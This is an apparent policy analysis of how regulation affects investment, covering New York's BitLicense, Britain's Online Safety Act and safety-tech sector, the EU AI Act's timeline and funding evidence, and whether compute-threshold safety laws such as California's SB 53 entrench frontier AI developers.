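*Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024) provides the best evidence that a licence can attract investors. It counts how many of 15 kinds of crypto law each American state had in force from 2010 to 2022 and compares this with more than 3,600 funding deals. In states with large financial sectors, having about 1.4 more kinds of law was associated with roughly 30% more capital. There was no significant relationship in other states.

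That result does not show that strict rules attract investment, because a state could score highly by passing laws that favor crypto companies. The 15 categories include tax exemptions, sandboxes and permission for state banks to hold crypto-assets. Crypto companies' lobbying was also more strongly linked to new laws in the financial states, so firms may have pushed for laws where they already planned to grow.

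The second part of the study examines a much more demanding rule, the BitLicense, which New York introduced in June 2015. Any firm that exchanges, holds or transmits crypto-assets for New Yorkers must obtain one. Applicants must submit detailed business plans and financial statements and meet capital requirements. Aquilina and colleagues compared New York crypto firms with similar firms in other states, 152 firms in all, from two years before the change to two years after. The New York firms raised about 26% more than the comparison implied, or $1.1 million each. This overall estimate was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for the firms' characteristics.

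The gains were clearer for the firms that investors find hardest to judge. Firms under two years old gained at least 70% relative to older ones, and the estimates for firms in their founding year were larger. Foreign investors increased their investment by about 73% relative to American ones, and investors who did not specialize in crypto by about 39% relative to specialists. After the GDPR, by contrast, foreign investors pulled back most. The BitLicense made firms disclose information that distant investors could not easily get themselves, whereas the GDPR gave investors new legal risks to assess and little new information about the firms.

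The study has two main weaknesses. Only one state introduced the licence, so the margins of error are probably too narrow, as in the GDPR studies that treat 24 countries as separate cases. The licence also applied to firms elsewhere that served New Yorkers. If an exchange in another state gave up its New York customers to avoid the licence, its funding may have fallen, which would make the New York firms look better by comparison. Aquilina and colleagues also compared New York's crypto firms with its other financial technology firms and still found gains, so a general boom in the city is an unlikely explanation.

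Young firms gained investment in New York but not in Soares's European data. This may be partly because the New York sample includes companies that write software for crypto platforms and do not need a licence themselves. They could benefit from their customers' new respectability without bearing the cost of compliance, whereas Soares's European firms all had to comply.

### Online safety law in Britain

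Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It requires online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and to protect children, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. This should create work for firms that check users' ages, detect abuse or filter harmful material. The government has counted these "safety tech" firms every year since 2020. The table combines figures from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The UK Safety Tech Sector* (2024) and the UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2026).

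| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £456 million | £623 million | £704 million |
| Growth in revenue | 20% | 37% | 13% |
| Outside investment | £65 million | £42 million | £24 million |
| Number of deals | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Average deal | £4.1 million | £2.3 million | £1.6 million |

The number of firms barely changed, rising from 143 in the 2024 report to 145 in the next. Investment was lower in 2024 than in 2020. The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sectoral Analysis 2021* (2021) reports that firms raised £39 million in 22 deals in 2020.

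The suppliers' revenue has more than tripled since 2019, but the Act can explain little of that growth directly. The 2023 figure mostly covers financial years that ended before the Act became law, and the 2024 figure mostly covers the year to spring 2024, which includes only a few months after it did. Firms may have bought tools early, since the government had announced its plans in 2019. But the suppliers earned £99 million less in 2024 than the £803 million DSIT had forecast, and the forecast date for reaching £1 billion has moved from 2025 to 2027.

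Some of the growth in 2024 may also have come from government purchases. Public contracts for online safety products and research doubled to £48 million, an increase equal to about 30% of the sector's extra revenue. The Act does not require police forces to buy digital forensics or schools to buy web filters, so these contracts are weak evidence of its effect on platforms.

The fall in investment is hard to interpret because a few deals make up so much of the total. Investment in British safety tech fell by 43% in 2024, while investment in British cybersecurity firms, which sell to many of the same kinds of customer, fell by 24%. Safety tech investment therefore fell by about 25% relative to cybersecurity. But one safety tech company, Unitary, raised more than £19 million in 2023, including a $15 million round in the month the Act became law. The other firms raised less than £23 million that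 year, about what the whole sector raised in 2024. Analysts also expected the value of safety tech deals worldwide to fall by about two-thirds in 2024, a larger fall than Britain's. The figures therefore do not show whether the Act raised or reduced investment.

These figures are also too early to show the effect of enforcement. Ofcom's main duties for platforms began to apply in March 2025, and the UK government report suggests that some platforms were waiting to see what compliance would require. The count excludes tools that large companies build for themselves. In February 2025 Google, OpenAI, Roblox and others backed a project to give away online safety software, which will help small platforms but may take customers from suppliers. Although the Act makes age checks compulsory for pornography sites, the number of firms offering age-related products at first fell from 66 to 60, because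 several very small ones closed.

### Why rules sometimes attract money

Permission to operate is worth most to investors when it opens a market that the law had blocked or divided. The EU's MiCA regulation replaced 27 national systems for crypto firms with one licence, and the UK FCA's sandbox gave start-ups a way into an industry that was already heavily regulated. Firms gain no such access from a law that requires a licence for something they could already do freely.

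Supervision can also attract investors by making clear which firms are sound or what a regulator will accept, as published guidance did for makers of heart devices. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that their findings also apply to AI regulation. That is more likely for small AI companies that investors know little about than for OpenAI or Google, whose products anyone can try. Whether the findings apply also depends on who bears the cost of regulation, since the young firms in New York included suppliers that did not need a licence.

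When a law creates customers for suppliers, investors in those suppliers need to know that the customers will have to buy the product and won't build it themselves. In Britain neither was clear in 2024, so the sector's revenue could grow while its investors held back.

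## What has the EU AI Act done to investment so far?

Nobody has yet shown that the EU AI Act raised or reduced investment in AI firms. Its most demanding requirements have not taken effect, and most of the direct evidence concerns reactions to the draft that the European Commission published in April 2021. European AI funding rose in 2025, but the size of the rise depends heavily on which investors one counts.

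### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few practices, such as AI that manipulates people harmfully or threatens their rights by scoring them unfairly. It treats certain other uses as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these, including software for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Others, covered by Annex I, are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks such as bias and poor accuracy, run a quality management system, show that the product meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

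Transparency duties cover many more firms. Firms must tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, label deepfakes, and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley.

The last group of duties applies to companies that make general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) explains that makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

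These duties start at different times. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the date for older general-purpose models, which comes from *Objectives, target group and application timeline* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
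| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the duties that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI content |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
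| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

By early December 2026, the Act's bans, transparency duties and duties for new general-purpose models applied, but no firm yet had to meet its duties for high-risk systems.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates for high-risk AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Its stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive for firms.

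For those eight months, an investor considering an AI hiring start-up could not be sure whether its duties would begin in August 2026 or more than a year later. The delay lowered the start-up's costs in the short run, but this doubt about the start date added to regulatory uncertainty. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a brief from a Spanish research foundation, argued in January that announcing strict rules and then postponing them would damage the EU's credibility without giving it the capital or scale it lacks.

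The Omnibus also lightened some duties. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. Some of the Act's other help for small firms now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a medium-sized firm. This should reduce the incentive to stay small, though it partly moves the threshold to a larger size. AI in machinery will mostly follow the machinery law, which the Commission must update with equivalent safety requirements by August 2028.

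The Act's exemption for systems already on the market could affect the timing of investment. If a firm lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without new certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 would be exempt from requirements that an identical tool launched in January 2028 would have to meet. Investors therefore have a reason to fund launches before the deadline, which could produce a rise in deals followed by a fall that looks like damage from the Act. The exemption may not last long for software that developers update often.

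### Share prices after the 2021 proposal

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper that the International Monetary Fund published in August, is an event study of the April 2021 proposal. An event study measures how far a share price moved on some news beyond what the wider market would explain. In its simplest form, the abnormal return of firm $i$ is

$$AR_i = R_i - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_m),$$

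where $R_i$ is the return on its shares, $R_m$ is the market's return, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ describe how the shares usually move with the market. Suppose $\alpha_i$ is zero and the shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If they gain 2% on a day when the market gains 1%, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

Firms with a deeper presence in the EU that were also hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns around the announcement. The paper attributes this to "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience of the EU's regulatory environment that helps a firm deal with a new law. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms with previous compliance experience or a stable, concentrated EU presence. Differences in size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it. These firms also increased the share of their revenue from the EU when their peers were less established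 there.

This is good evidence that investors expected the law to favour some firms over others, but it does not show whether they expected it to help or harm AI firms overall. If an experienced firm did 2 points better than a firm new to Europe after the news, it could have lost 1% of its value while the newcomer lost 3%, or gained 3% while the newcomer gained 1%.

The study also concerns companies with traded shares, so it cannot show what happened to start-ups that depend on venture funding. Nor does the April 2021 reaction show how investors valued the duties that now apply to frontier developers. Fudan University's AI governance centre explains that legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during later negotiations, after systems such as ChatGPT had spread.

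### Medical AI

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) uses six years of data to compare approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, new patent filings and venture funding for healthcare AI companies before and after the Act's announcement. Its sources include the US Food and Drug Administration, a European register of health AI products, the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database and the OECD.

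No sustained, statistically significant change appeared except in the OECD data, where averages differed between EU and non-EU countries. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the gap may have existed before the announcement.

The lack of change is unsurprising, since AI in medical devices is among the last uses to face the high-risk duties. The Act was still a proposal in 2022, so firms seeking approval that year had no new duties to meet. But the result counts against the claim that the announcement alone caused a large, lasting fall in approvals.

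A finding of no significant change is much weaker evidence against a moderate fall than against a large one. Suppose EU approvals averaged 40 a year and the estimated change had a standard error of 8. A study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it were at least 22 approvals a year, or about 2.8 standard errors. If the law prevented 10 approvals a year, a quarter of the total, the study would usually not detect the effect.

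The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. A comparison of investment in the years before and after the proposal therefore includes the effects of both laws. Any fall could have come from the device rules, and a loss from one law could have hidden a gain from something else.

### Fewer new AI start-ups?

The evidence least favourable to the Act concerns start-up formation. A difference-in-differences comparison of more than 55,000 AI start-ups recorded in Crunchbase from 2005 to 2023 found that formation fell significantly in the EU relative to the United States after April 2021. The result holds after accounting for the rest of the world and the GDPR.

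The Act probably doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so roughly 13 of the 32 months after the proposal came during a boom centred on American companies. That boom would have widened the gap even without the Act if it led more Americans than Europeans to found AI companies, or simply to describe their companies as AI. A comparison that stopped in October 2022 would avoid this problem, but would have only 18 months of data after the proposal.

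The GDPR estimate is another reason for doubt. In the same data, the GDPR had only a slight, temporary effect on AI start-ups in 2018, despite its enforceable duties and large fines. The AI Act was only a proposal with no legal force throughout this period. It could still have done more damage because it targets AI directly, but the American boom is a simpler explanation for the difference.

Tomić and Dragičević, by contrast, conclude from patent data that the Act has not suppressed AI innovation, though their method has the weaknesses described earlier for privacy patents.

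### European AI funding since 2021

Between 2020 and 2025, Europe raised about a tenth as much venture capital for AI as the United States did, but nearly a quarter as much for everything else. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI received 18% of Europe's €252 billion in venture capital (about €45 billion) and 34% of America's €1.33 trillion (about €452 billion). AI's share of European venture capital has since risen to 27%.

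The wider gap in AI could mean that the Act deterred investors, but it could also reflect a shortage of large European investors. EU investors provide most of the money for EU AI start-ups in rounds under €10 million, but their participation falls to 26% in deals above €25 million. Most of the later-stage money comes from the United States and Britain. American investors pulled back most after the GDPR, so any similar effect from the AI Act should be easiest to see in these large rounds.

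Annual totals for European AI venture capital are less reliable than they look. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of adding them up from one OECD source. The changes in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's totals.

| AI venture capital ($ billion) | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 | Change, 2021–25 |
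|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All European countries | 41.1 | 23.7 | 62.0 | +162% | +51% |
| Without Britain | 18.2 | 13.2 | 18.7 | +42% | +3% |
| Sum of the EU member states | 14.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | +30% | −7% |
| The source's own EU total | 42.0 | 30.0 | 39.5 | +32% | −6% |

British investors put roughly $33 billion into IT infrastructure in 2025, about 54% of that year's total for all countries and more than the entire 2024 total. The data record the investor's country, so a London fund's stake in a Californian company would count as British money. The 162% rise is therefore weak evidence about European start-ups.

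The two EU rows should match, but the source's EU total is about 2.8 times the sum of its member-state figures, and Bertamini and colleagues could not reconcile them. Both rows show funding rising by about 30% in 2025 but remaining slightly below its 2021 level. Neither row shows the Act's effect, because there is no comparison group. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which would have reduced funding with or without the Act.

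A few very large deals also dominate the totals elsewhere. Mega-deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, according to OECD figures cited by Bertamini and colleagues. If the value of mega-deals halved and all other investment stayed the same, the total would fall by more than a third.

There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, and February's figures show how hard the year will be to interpret. HumanXAI (2026), a newsletter that quotes Crunchbase, reports that start-ups worldwide raised a record $189 billion that month and that three companies took 83% of it. Those three raised about $157 billion in one month, compared with $58 billion for all European start-ups in all of 2025. A study of total funding that included February 2026 would mostly measure whether Europe had a company that raised that much.

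### Why a clean estimate is hard

The ChatGPT boom came between the Commission's proposal and the first duties, so any comparison of funding before and after the Act also includes the effect of the boom. The triple difference that researchers used for the GDPR would not solve this, because the industry the AI Act affects most is also the one that boomed.

The Act's effect on investment also has no single start date. Firms could respond to the proposal in 2021, the final text in 2024, the duties as they begin, or the postponement of the high-risk duties from August 2026. Some will have already spent money preparing for those high-risk duties. That spending is an effect of the Act, but a study that treated August 2026 as the start would put it in the "before" period.

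American firms make a poor comparison group for estimating the Act's effect on investment because the Act covers any company that sells AI in the EU or whose AI produces output used there. The duties for advanced general-purpose models fall largely on American developers, so the spillovers that complicate the GDPR estimates could be larger for the AI Act.

The EU is also spending public money on AI while regulating it. The European Commission describes the Act as part of a wider package that includes support for innovation and shared computing centres called AI Factories. European funding could rise because of this support even if the Act discouraged some investors.

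Finally, researchers have few independent cases to compare. In a separate analysis of AI hiring and employment, Bertamini and colleagues studied 24 European countries over six years. By one measure, a few countries accounted for so much of the variation that the data were equivalent to only about 2.3 independent cases. More years of data would not help if the same countries still dominated. A study of the Act has a similar problem, because one law applied to all 27 member states on the same dates.

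### Forecasts, surveys and open letters

The best-known figure on the Act's effect on investment is a 2021 forecast by the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, that the law would cut AI investment by 20%. The forecast came three years before the EU adopted the final text. Tech Monitor reported that others disputed the figure and that the centre stood by it. Annual funding totals alone cannot confirm or refute it.

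Surveys show what firms expected to happen. One survey on the draft Act, which ActuIA described, covered 113 European start-ups and seven venture capital funds, and the answers alarmed its organisers. But only 65% of the start-ups had been familiar with the law beforehand, so about 40 were judging rules they barely knew. In mid-2025, according to Vestbee, more than thirty founders and investors signed an open letter warning that the Act would discourage investment. The signatories know the market well, but they also stood to gain from lighter rules, and their warning was a prediction.

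Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. That is enough to identify which parts of the law cause practical problems, but not to estimate how much those problems reduce investment.

Funcas predicts the Act's effect on investment from what happened after the GDPR. That comparison uses measured data, unlike the forecasts and letters. But almost all of the GDPR's duties took effect on one day and covered nearly every firm, while the AI Act's heaviest duties cover particular uses and begin in stages. The GDPR's effects also seem to have faded after the first few months, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of a law that keeps changing.

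Investors can also use their money to bargain over the rules. At a summit in Paris, private investors pledged to fund European AI on the condition that regulation be simplified. Tech Policy Press asks whether they would have invested anyway. If so, the pledge is not evidence that the Act had been keeping money out, because the investors lost nothing by asking for lighter rules.

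## Would AI safety rules entrench the frontier developers?

The answer depends mostly on which firms the rules cover. Disclosure laws for the largest developers, such as California's SB 53, probably do little to protect those developers from competition, because smaller firms are exempt and the costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Duties on every firm that sells or uses AI in sensitive areas burden small firms much more. A requirement for approval before release could help whichever firms get approval first. All of this is inference from how the rules work and from what happened in other industries. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, too recently for there to be good evidence of its effect on competition.

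### The case that rules protect incumbents

The venture investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, is one of the best-known proponents of this argument. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that a proposed federal safety rule would burden small developers with costs that richer laboratories could absorb. Marc Andreessen, another venture investor, made a similar argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared companies that ask for AI rules to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while religious campaigners made the moral case for it.

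Part of the argument that safety rules would entrench the frontier developers is that fixed compliance costs are a larger burden for small firms. Licensing would be worse for newcomers because the agency could delay their releases for months, while established developers would have a record with the agency and staff who know its forms. Approval rules for high-risk medical devices gave the first makers a similar head start.

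The frontier developers' influence over the rules may matter most in the long run. Few people outside these companies know how to test a frontier model, so regulators have to rely on them for advice. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety plans, and today's large developers mostly decide what those practices are. A company that later grows large enough to be covered by the law will have to address those practices in its own plan.

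The expert community is also small. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California agency that receives SB 53's incident reports. These moves show how easily regulators and developers could come to share the same assumptions, though they aren't evidence of bias in the report.

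The main reply to the concern about entrenchment is that a law can exempt small firms, as most recent American proposals try to do. A second reply is that very few companies could afford to compete at the frontier anyway. The strength of both replies depends on how the law is designed.

### Disclosure duties for the largest developers

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models all require developers to disclose information, but they cover different companies. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its maker. It is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps.

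| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | About 10²³ for basic duties, more than 10²⁵ for the strictest |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay, for models above 10²⁵ |
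| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer that meets both tests must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models.

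A developer with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations but less than $500 million in revenue has much less to do. Its transparency report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, which it could probably write in a day. It must also report critical incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. *Trust but Verify* notes that Illinois has a similar framework.

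The European rules cover smaller firms because they have no revenue test. A start-up that trains a large general-purpose model has to document it and summarize its training data. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are exempt from some of this paperwork if training used less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Above that threshold, a firm with 50 employees has the same basic duties as Google.

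### Duties on every high-risk system, and approval before release

A rule can instead cover everyone who makes or uses AI for sensitive decisions, however small the model. The AI Act does this for hiring, credit scoring and other high-risk uses from December 2027. Makers must do most of the work, while firms that deploy the systems must follow the instructions, monitor the results and assign trained people to oversee them.

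Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the closest American equivalent. It would have required many deployers to run risk programmes and assess the impact of their systems, with some relief for firms with fewer than 50 employees. The state abandoned that approach before any court ruled on it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

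Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires approval before release. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have come closer by requiring safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted would go further in one respect, by letting the government block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* says the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to block a model.

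A government power to block dangerous models is less of a barrier to new developers than a licence that every developer needs. Most new developers would never have a model blocked, but they would still have to produce evidence to persuade the government not to block one.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer and a start-up

Suppose SB 53 makes a large developer employ eight extra people at $250,000 each, or $2 million a year. *SB 53 FAQs*, written in 2025 about an earlier draft of the bill, reports an expert estimate that a training run at the law's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. At $80 million a run, a year of compliance would cost 2.5% as much as one run. EconoTimes associates leading models with about 10²⁷ operations. At the same price per operation, a run of that size would cost $800 million, and a year of compliance would cost 0.25% as much.

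*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* estimates the cost of complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules at €400,000 for some types of system. For a start-up, that is about a third of the median European venture deal in Jia and colleagues' 2018 sample, which was $1.42 million, or about €1.2 million at the time.

| | Compliance cost | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, disclosure law | $2 million | One training run at 10²⁶ | 2.5% |
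| Large developer, disclosure law | $2 million | One training run at 10²⁷ | 0.25% |
| Start-up, high-risk rules | €400,000 | Median European deal, 2017–18 | 33% |
| Start-up, high-risk rules | €400,000 | A €4 million seed round | 10% |

If the start-up spends €100,000 a month, a €400,000 compliance cost would use up four months of its money before it has sold anything. That estimate is high, and the EU's simplified quality system for smaller firms should lower the cost. But even a quarter of that amount would be 8% of the median deal.

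The $2 million is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If SB 53 cost ten times as much, that would still be only 4% of revenue for a company right at the $500 million line, and much less for the market leaders.

### How the duties reach exempt firms

A small firm may have to follow a law that doesn't apply to it, because its customers must comply. Suppose a large software company sells a credit-scoring system and buys the part that reads payslips from a ten-person start-up. The large company must show that the whole system is accurate and unbiased, so it needs the start-up's test results and data records. The AI Act requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the start-up will provide.

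Answering customers' questionnaires can be expensive for a start-up when every customer asks for something different. If 20 customers each send a questionnaire that takes 60 hours to answer, at €80 an hour the start-up spends €96,000. If all 20 accepted one standard set of documents that took 100 hours to prepare, and each then asked questions that took five hours to answer, it would spend €16,000. Standard contract terms could therefore help small suppliers more than another exemption would.

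A supplier's ability to cover a loss is harder to standardize. A customer facing a fine of up to €15 million may want its supplier to pay if the supplier's component caused the violation. A start-up with €2 million in the bank can't credibly promise that, but Microsoft can. European websites seem to have made a similar calculation after the GDPR took effect, when they kept Google and dropped smaller vendors.

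Duties can also help small firms that buy from large ones. Developers of general-purpose models must give the companies that build on them the documentation they need to comply themselves, so each customer does not have to test the model from scratch. A start-up might then choose the supplier with the best documentation, which will usually be one of the largest developers. SB 53 could also add terms to customers' contracts, because a developer with 15 days to report an incident will probably want its customers to report problems to it sooner.

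### The weakness of compute thresholds

Lawmakers use training computation because developers can estimate it before training begins and because it used to be a fair guide to what a model could do, though it is now a much worse one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning after the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum. SB 53 also counts that stage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a difference in counting can't explain the low totals.

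Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs isn't a frontier model, even if it is among the most capable in the world and its maker earns billions. Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold, and it would have to publish a safety plan for that model. It would not have to publish transparency reports for its models below the threshold, and the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

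A company that never crossed the line would escape the law altogether. That could soon describe capable developers, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, guessed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods discovered since then make training about three times as efficient. On those guesses, a developer could now match it with

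$$\frac{3 \times 10^{26}}{3} = 10^{26}$$

operations, which is exactly at the line. SB 53 covers only models above it.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that some critics feared developers would deliberately stay below the law's threshold. This seems unlikely for a disclosure law, since few companies would weaken a product worth billions to avoid $2 million in paperwork. A long approval process would give them a far stronger reason to stay below it.

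Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Other developers keep their training totals secret, so outsiders can't easily check this.

Sacks objects that the lower line would catch much smaller companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (October 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the price used above, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $8 million today. If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, the same run will cost about $1.3 million in five years, which an ordinary start-up could pay for out of an early funding round.

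A revenue test would largely solve that problem. IT之家 describes Anthropic's recommendation as covering models from large developers. If Congress kept a $500 million test, a start-up with a 10²⁵ model would have few duties or none. California's legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and later raised it from $100 million to $500 million. But some well-funded laboratories have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, so it would have to file only SB 53's short report even if it trained a model above 10²⁶.

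The American argument also matters less because developers above the EU's 10²⁵-FLOP threshold that sell their models in Europe already have to meet the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models. For them, a similar American law would mostly add a second set of reports.

Lawmakers could set thresholds by a model's measured abilities instead of its training compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that this measure leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. A rule that used pretraining loss would also cover any small company that found an unusually efficient method. This may be right for safety, but it would remove the protection that a compute threshold gives companies without much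 money.

California has a weak way to update its thresholds. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power to address opponents' concerns.

### Do incumbents want regulation?

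Some frontier developers want AI safety rules, but they disagree about which ones. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models while sparing smaller companies. His testimony is probably the best evidence for the claim that incumbents want regulation to keep rivals out. The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and said that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

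The companies also split over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

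The legislature amended SB 53 to raise the revenue test, drop independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers keep their internal risk assessments out of public reports. These changes helped the companies covered by the law and released some smaller ones from its full duties. If incumbents had expected the law to protect them, they should have asked for stricter duties and a lower revenue test. The industry did influence the rules, but mostly to weaken them. This is also a form of capture, and arguably a worse one for safety, but it doesn't keep start-ups out.

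Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. It gains if customers and governments value its reputation for safety, and new duties may cost it less than they cost its rivals because it already employs people who do similar work. Its proposals also go well beyond disclosure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that chief executive Dario Amodei has put forward, including outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But Anthropic chose a threshold that it expected to affect its own models most, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted only to burden its rivals.

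Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument are hardest to separate on open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips that all these models run on, organized an open letter against limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports in Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and that Anthropic didn't sign. He notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and argues that its preferred rules would ban what makes such models useful. Such limits would reduce competition from free alternatives, but they would also address a real difficulty, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

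Open-weight developers have asked for lighter rules. In July 2025 Meta, then the best-known American open-weight developer, refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying the EU's approach would hold back frontier models and the European companies that build on them. The same month Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, joined other European executives in asking the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years.

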